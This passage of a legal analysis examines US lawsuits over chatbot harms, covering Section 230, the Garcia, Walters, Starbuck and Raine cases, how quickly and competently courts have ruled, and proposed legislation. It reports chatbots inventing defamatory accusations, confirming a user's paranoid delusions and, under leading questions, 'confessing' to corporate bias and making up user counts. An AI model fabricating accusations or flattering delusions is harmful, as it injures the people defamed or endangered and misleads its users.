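Starbuck may still lose at summary judgment. His lawyer acknowledged that the two people who approached him would probably have to be named and questioned. The court has not seen the letters, and Google cannot predict from a warning about one invented crime what its AI will invent next. His case would be much stronger if internal records showed that Google staff understood the pattern, could have blocked answers about him, and chose not to.

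### Whose information is it?

Section 230 could end such a case without the court considering fault or damage, but it covers only information that came from another "information content provider". The statute, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same statement, and a service that helped create it is not protected.

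The argument against immunity follows from the definition. A chatbot's model composes the words of its answer, and the company that built and runs the model is at least partly responsible for them. The answer is therefore the company's own information, and perhaps also someone else's. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take this position in *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026).

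Defenders of immunity can reply that the model learned from text that other people wrote, and that it recombines this text only when a user asks. The user picks the subject and often supplies the facts. Federal courts in California also remove protection only if a service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", which requires more than some involvement in producing the words (quoted in Tushnet (2026), *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Defenders could argue that a general-purpose model that handles true and false requests in the same way is a neutral tool, and that the user is responsible for any illegality. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* also argues for immunity and rejects the view that ChatGPT co-creates its output.

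This defense is persuasive when the harmful claim came from a user or a source, but it fails when the model made the claim up. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes this point and adds Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered. A columnist who invents a crime can still be liable, even though every word in the column was already in use.

### Advertisements, moderation and recommendations

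The closest rulings are about advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, to promote cryptocurrency fraud on Facebook. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss his suit because Meta's role in optimizing and generating the ads raised factual questions that Section 230 could not settle. The case later moved into discovery, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

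Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court went further in *Bouck v. Meta* on 24 March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. When a Reuters journalist tested the tool by asking for an ad about earning 10% a week, it added a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired such language, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta", as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him. If the plaintiffs could prove their account, Section 230 would not protect the company.

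On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs blamed Meta only for promoting ads that the scammers had written. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that the *Bouck* ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material from a model, as opposed to text that the model copies verbatim from a user or another source.

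In June 2026 Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' claims because a federal securities statute barred them. To avoid Section 230, they had argued that Meta helped write the false ads, which made their case a claim about false statements in the sale of securities. Other judges could still find his reasoning on Section 230 persuasive, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that appeals courts may never adopt it.

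Companies also use AI to moderate and recommend other people's posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a user's claims over the suspension of his accounts. Removing someone else's posts is a publisher's decision whether an employee or an AI system makes it, so a company whose AI writes the content can draw little support from the ruling.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia read Section 230 more narrowly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so the statute did not bar claims based on it. That is hard to reconcile with *Suddeth*. If choosing someone else's video counts as a company's own speech, writing a new sentence should count even more clearly. But even a judge who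 prefers *Suddeth* could deny immunity for a chatbot's statements, because the scammers in that case had written the ads themselves.

### Whether chatbot companies have used Section 230

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments in *Starbuck*. In *Walters*, OpenAI did not list it among its main grounds in either its summary judgment brief or its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023). The 2023 brief made the related argument that ChatGPT helps users draft text and so does not "publish" anything to them. Judge Cason did not rest her later decision on that argument.

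Accounts of *Garcia* conflict on whether Character Technologies invoked Section 230. Semafor reports that the company relied on it as well as the First Amendment. The passage from the company's motion in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* mentions only the First Amendment and state tort law. Judge Conway would not yet treat the output as speech and, according to Quinn Emanuel, left publisher-type defenses undecided.

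The companies may have avoided claiming Section 230 immunity because they expected to lose. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Claiming immunity also conflicts with a First Amendment defense that treats the words as the company's own expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes this trade-off for platforms that add their own content, but doubts that courts will always give them First Amendment protection when they lose Section 230 immunity.

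### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a chatbot quotes a defamatory sentence from a website word for word and names the source. Section 230 probably protects the company, because somebody else wrote the sentence and the model added nothing. A plaintiff could cite *Anderson* and argue that choosing the quotation was the company's own expression, but would do better to sue whoever wrote the sentence. If the chatbot attributes the sentence to the wrong person, Section 230 should not cover the attribution, because the chatbot added it.

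A summary of a web page is a harder case, because the wording is new even when the meaning is the same. Under the material-contribution test, a faithful summary of a false accusation should be protected, since everything defamatory in it came from the page. A judge who treated all newly generated text as the company's creation would disagree. The material-contribution test seems better here, because it depends on where the harm came from. It would not protect a summary that changed "accused of theft" to "convicted of theft".

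A user who supplies a falsehood is its information content provider. Someone might tell a chatbot that a neighbor stole money and ask for a letter to the landlord. If the chatbot only corrects the grammar, the company has a good Section 230 defense, and the user who sends the letter is the obvious defendant. If the chatbot adds an invented police report, *Bouck* suggests that the company is responsible for the addition, even though the user's request prompted it.

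The case for Section 230 immunity is weakest when a chatbot invents an accusation, which is what Walters and Starbuck both complained about. Section 230 lets an injured person sue whoever originally provided the information. No website or user provided the invented accusations, so immunity for the company could leave nobody to sue. In Walters's case, Riehl had supplied a link to a real complaint, but it did not accuse Walters of anything.

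## How fast, consistent and competent the courts have been

Speed in these cases can mean how long a plaintiff waits for a first ruling on whether the law recognizes the claim at all, how long both sides wait for a final judgment, or how long everyone else waits for an appellate ruling that other judges must follow. The table counts from the date of each lawsuit to early December 2026.

| Case | Plaintiff sued | First ruling on the claims | Final judgment | Appellate ruling |
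|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | 22 October 2024 | 21 May 2025 (7 months) | None; settlement in January 2026 (14 months) | None |
| *Walters* | June 2023 | January 2024 (7 months) | 19 May 2025 (23 months) | None reported |
| *Raine* | 26 August 2025 | None reported after 15 months | None | None |
| *Starbuck* | 22 October 2025 | 24 July 2026 (9 months) | None | None |

It is not unusual to wait seven to nine months for a ruling on a motion to dismiss. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), Google filed its motion within four weeks, the lawyers argued it in March and Judge Adams ruled in July. Final judgments are much rarer. A judge has ruled on the evidence in only one of the four cases, *Walters*, and that took almost two years.

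Companies can change their products sooner than that. Character Technologies added parental controls and later barred users under eighteen from open-ended chat, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court had required these changes. A lawsuit may therefore affect a company's conduct well before it produces any law, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the bad publicity that came with it.

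### How *Garcia* ended

After Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, Character Technologies and Google asked her for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE explains that a federal judge can allow this when a case involves a controlling and debatable question of law and an early answer might significantly speed up the case. Garcia's side replied that the speech question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that answering it would do little to advance her lawsuit (Mealey's *Family* (2025)). Conway declined to consider four outside briefs on whether to allow the appeal, calling them unhelpful (Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025)).

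She refused permission on 15 July. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons: the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and the appeals court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, not just a point of law. The first reason is debatable. If an appeals court had accepted all of FIRE's argument, most of the case would have been defeated. But the court could have held that the output was speech and still let claims about missing age checks go forward.

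Both sides then began preparing for summary judgment. Character Technologies hoped to use evidence to change Conway's mind about speech, and Garcia's lawyers wanted to question executives about what they had known of the risks and when, MLex reported. Before either side got that far, a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case. In February, an Orlando law firm was asking for a share of the pending settlement, which it said the other lawyers had negotiated without telling it (Law360, *Garcia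 v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

The settlement left the May 2025 order as the court's final ruling on the main questions. Nobody had tested whether the app's design caused Sewell's death, whether Google's contribution made it liable, or whether evidence about how the model works would show that its output is speech. FIRE had warned that without an early appeal the speech ruling could go unreviewed for years, and that now seems likely. Starbuck's first chatbot suit, against Meta, resolved even fewer legal questions. He filed it six months before he sued Google and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal.

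### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The pace of *Raine* now depends on a much larger group of cases. In November 2025, seven other plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their suits and the Raines' together. In all eight suits, the plaintiffs blamed the same model, GPT-4o. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 others, and argued that questioning them separately in each case would waste everyone's time. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had brought a later suit.

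Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February 2026, when the group had grown to twelve suits. He paused all of them until a permanent judge took over, so nobody could file motions over discovery or continue to challenge the complaints. The Raines had sued more than two months before any of the others, but during the pause they could not get a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

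The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman. By 1 December 2026 he had 33 of them, including one from a Lebanese father whose fifteen-year-old son had died that April (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). He appears not to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product, or to have set a trial date. Plaintiffs keep bringing new kinds of claim. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court over advice about her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

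In California's coordinated social media cases, the judge let the negligence claim proceed in October 2023, and the first jury verdict came 29 months later, in March 2026. At that pace, the first ChatGPT verdict would come more than two years after Schulman decides which claims can proceed. Coordination has probably delayed the Raines' case, but it means one judge will decide the shared legal questions for all 33 suits.

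The same courthouse acted within days when a plaintiff asked for something narrower. On 9 April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had taken "less than one business day" to do what OpenAI had refused to do for months. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, as soon as it learned of the situation. The woman alleges that she had already reported the abuse and that a safety employee had reversed an automatic suspension in August 2025.

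Kahn could move quickly because a temporary restraining order only preserves the situation until the court can examine it. He did not have to decide whether OpenAI was liable, and keeping a suspended account suspended put little burden on the company. Courts can evidently respond fast to an immediate danger from a chatbot user, but the order did not bring them any closer to a rule on liability.

### The wait for an appeals court

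In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, closed off one way to get early guidance. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* concerned thousands of lawsuits over Facebook and Instagram. Meta had tried to have claims dismissed under Section 230, largely failed, and appealed without the trial judge's permission.

Meta relied on a narrow exception to the rule that a party must wait for a final judgment before appealing. The exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important question separate from the merits, if an appeal after final judgment would come too late to be effective. Whether it would come too late depended on whether Section 230 protects a company from being sued at all or only from liability. A trial would destroy protection from being sued, but an appeals court can restore protection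 from liability afterwards by overturning the judgment.

Meta pointed to the statute's phrase "No cause of action may be brought". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, read the phrase as overriding inconsistent state law, and noted that Congress has granted immunity from suit in plain words elsewhere. She held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, so Meta had to wait to appeal. The trial judge's ruling also failed the other two conditions, because the judge was willing to reconsider the question later and the defense depended on what each plaintiff alleged. The only other federal appeals court to decide the question directly, in Denver, reached the same result in 2016.

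The decision spares plaintiffs some delay. Meta's appeals began in 2024, and the court did not rule until August 2026 that it could not hear them. Under the decision, a chatbot company that loses a Section 230 argument in these federal courts must wait for a final judgment before appealing, unless the trial judge allows an early appeal, and it may well settle first. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal right away, so the first appellate rulings on chatbots may come from cases that plaintiffs lose early. The decision does not govern *Raine*, because California's state courts have their own rules on early review.

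Social media cases may provide guidance sooner. On 9 June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn the March verdict against Meta and YouTube, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* suggests that these cases could show early on where Section 230 and the First Amendment stop protecting companies. The law firm cautions that the comparison is imperfect because chatbots write their own text.

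### Disagreement and difference

Most of the apparent conflicts between rulings so far come from differences in the evidence available or in state procedure, rather than from courts answering the same legal question differently on similar facts. Walters lost and Starbuck's case survived largely because the judge in Walters had evidence, while the judge in Starbuck had only a complaint. Google told the Delaware Superior Court that defamation plaintiffs should have to meet a stricter test at the start of a case, citing decisions that drew on federal cases. Adams found no Delaware authority for that and applied the state's usual lenient test. The same complaint might have failed in federal court, but because of a known difference in procedure rather than a disagreement about chatbots.

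The courts' consistency is harder to judge on the product question. Conway applied Florida law and the judge in the October 2023 social media ruling applied California law, so both could be right about their own states. But neither state had a settled answer for software, and the two judges reasoned differently about whether something intangible can be a product. A company that offers the same chatbot nationwide has to plan for both answers.

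The First Amendment is the same in every state, so differences in state law don't explain why judges disagree about it. The Illinois federal judge in *Angelilli* treated Roblox's allegedly addictive features as protected expression. The California judge who upheld the social media verdict found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, and held that the First Amendment did not bar liability for that harm. These two judges would probably disagree about a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter its users.

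*Lyons v. OpenAI* may soon provide an unusually clean test of whether state and federal courts rule consistently. A man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his paranoid beliefs. First County Bank, representing the mother's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, and its suit is part of the coordinated group. Emily Lyons, representing the son's estate, sued in federal court in the same city. Both suits make the same claims, including one under a California consumer law. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the *Lyons* case or pause it until the state courts had finished.

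Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026, writing that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. Whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions that led to the mother's death is a different causal question from whether it led to the son's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims could also be decided differently, because OpenAI might have known that users were at risk of harming themselves but not that they might harm other people.

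His reasons would justify different verdicts but not different answers on whether ChatGPT is a product, since the software and the conversations are the same in both cases. If Schulman and Seeborg disagree on that question under California law, it will be hard to attribute the disagreement to the facts or the stage of the case.

### Legal skill and technical understanding

A judge can reason well about law while misunderstanding software, so this section assesses the two separately. Legal competence means finding the right question, applying the right standard and giving reasons that others can check. Most of the rulings do fairly well on this measure. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that its own earlier opinions had sometimes called Section 230 "immunity from suit", and explained why that loose wording was not binding. Adams corrected Google's claim that Starbuck had to present clear and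 convincing evidence of actual malice in his complaint, because that standard applies only to proof later in the case. The reasoning is thinnest on the newest questions, such as why a model's words might not be speech, which Conway discussed in only a few lines.

The *Starbuck* ruling is the most worrying on technical competence, which means having an accurate picture of what the system can do. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked politically. Google replied that someone had manipulated it into saying so. Adams called Starbuck's theory sensational, but before any evidence she would not rule out that the AI could "review and understand its own programming", that it knew Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately.

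The theory is very unlikely to be true. A language model produces text by predicting which words come next. Unless its developer connects it to other systems, it cannot read its own code, consult records of its training or look up what it told other users. Models can sometimes describe their own habits correctly, but that ability would not reveal what a company's executives intended. Leading questions can also get a confession out of many chatbots. The AI's count of the users who received false statements about Starbuck is no more reliable, since a model can easily invent a number.

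Adams had a legal reason for her caution, since she had to read the complaint in Starbuck's favor and had no evidence about how Google's AI works. But she also noted that Delaware judges do not have to draw unreasonable inferences, and she could have applied that limit here. Her ruling on actual malice had other support, mainly Starbuck's letters to Google. She relied more heavily on the AI's own statement in her ruling on publication, where she called its figure of 2.8 million users the "necessary link" between the false statements and people who had read them. If other judges follow her, plaintiffs could support an accusation of corporate malice by prompting a company's chatbot to say that the company acted with malice.

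Expert evidence could correct this fairly easily. An engineer could testify about what information the model had access to when it answered. Google's logs, if it kept them, could show how many people received the statements. An expert could also examine the full conversation that led to the confession and, if Google preserved the same version of the model, ask it neutral questions many times to see whether it repeated the claim.

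The record in *Walters* is less reassuring because only OpenAI provided expert evidence about the technology. Judge Cason may well have been right to rely on it, but such evidence doesn't help a judge much unless both sides provide it. A single defamation plaintiff may struggle to pay for an expert who can challenge a large AI company. The firms behind the coordinated ChatGPT suits have already retained several experts, so Schulman should get a better-tested account than Cason had. Judges can also appoint their own experts, and probably should in cases like *Starbuck*.

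### Courts or a statute

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which brought *Garcia* and many of the ChatGPT suits, want courts to apply traditional product liability law to technology companies. The early cases offer some support for that approach. Judges have been able to distinguish between a role-playing app used by a fourteen-year-old, a summary that its only reader doubted, and false accusations that continued after written complaints. Garcia's case went forward and Walters lost, and both results seem reasonable on their facts. Discovery can also force companies to produce internal records that a legislature might never see. Mistakes have limited effect too, since Adams's remark about self-knowledge is not binding. The American Law Institute could later draw on these rulings to offer courts and legislatures a more orderly set of rules.

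This argument assumes that cases will produce rulings, but settlements and delays have so far prevented many of them. It also assumes that judges can foresee the effects of their rules. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST, doubts this. He argues that strict liability for AI reflects "epistemological arrogance", because courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits of AI elsewhere, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm. Goldman fears that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry. He suggested that a moratorium on state AI laws that congressional Republicans had proposed might reduce that risk, depending on its wording. A moratorium that covered these lawsuits would protect companies but leave families with no claim.

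Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want a statute for nearly the opposite reason. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over harm those systems cause. It would resolve whether AI systems are products, a question judges have faced since *Garcia*, and no company could avoid the answer by settling a case. A statute could also protect people who never sue. According to JURIST, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, while Schulman has 33 cases.

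McGinnis's doubts apply to legislators too, though they can hold hearings, commission research and amend a rule that works badly. The case for a statute is strongest on questions of definition, such as whether a chatbot is a product or whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes. It is weaker on negligence and causation, which depend on what happened to one person. Congress cannot decide by statute how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, so companies would probably challenge a new law on First Amendment grounds, and the courts would have to decide.
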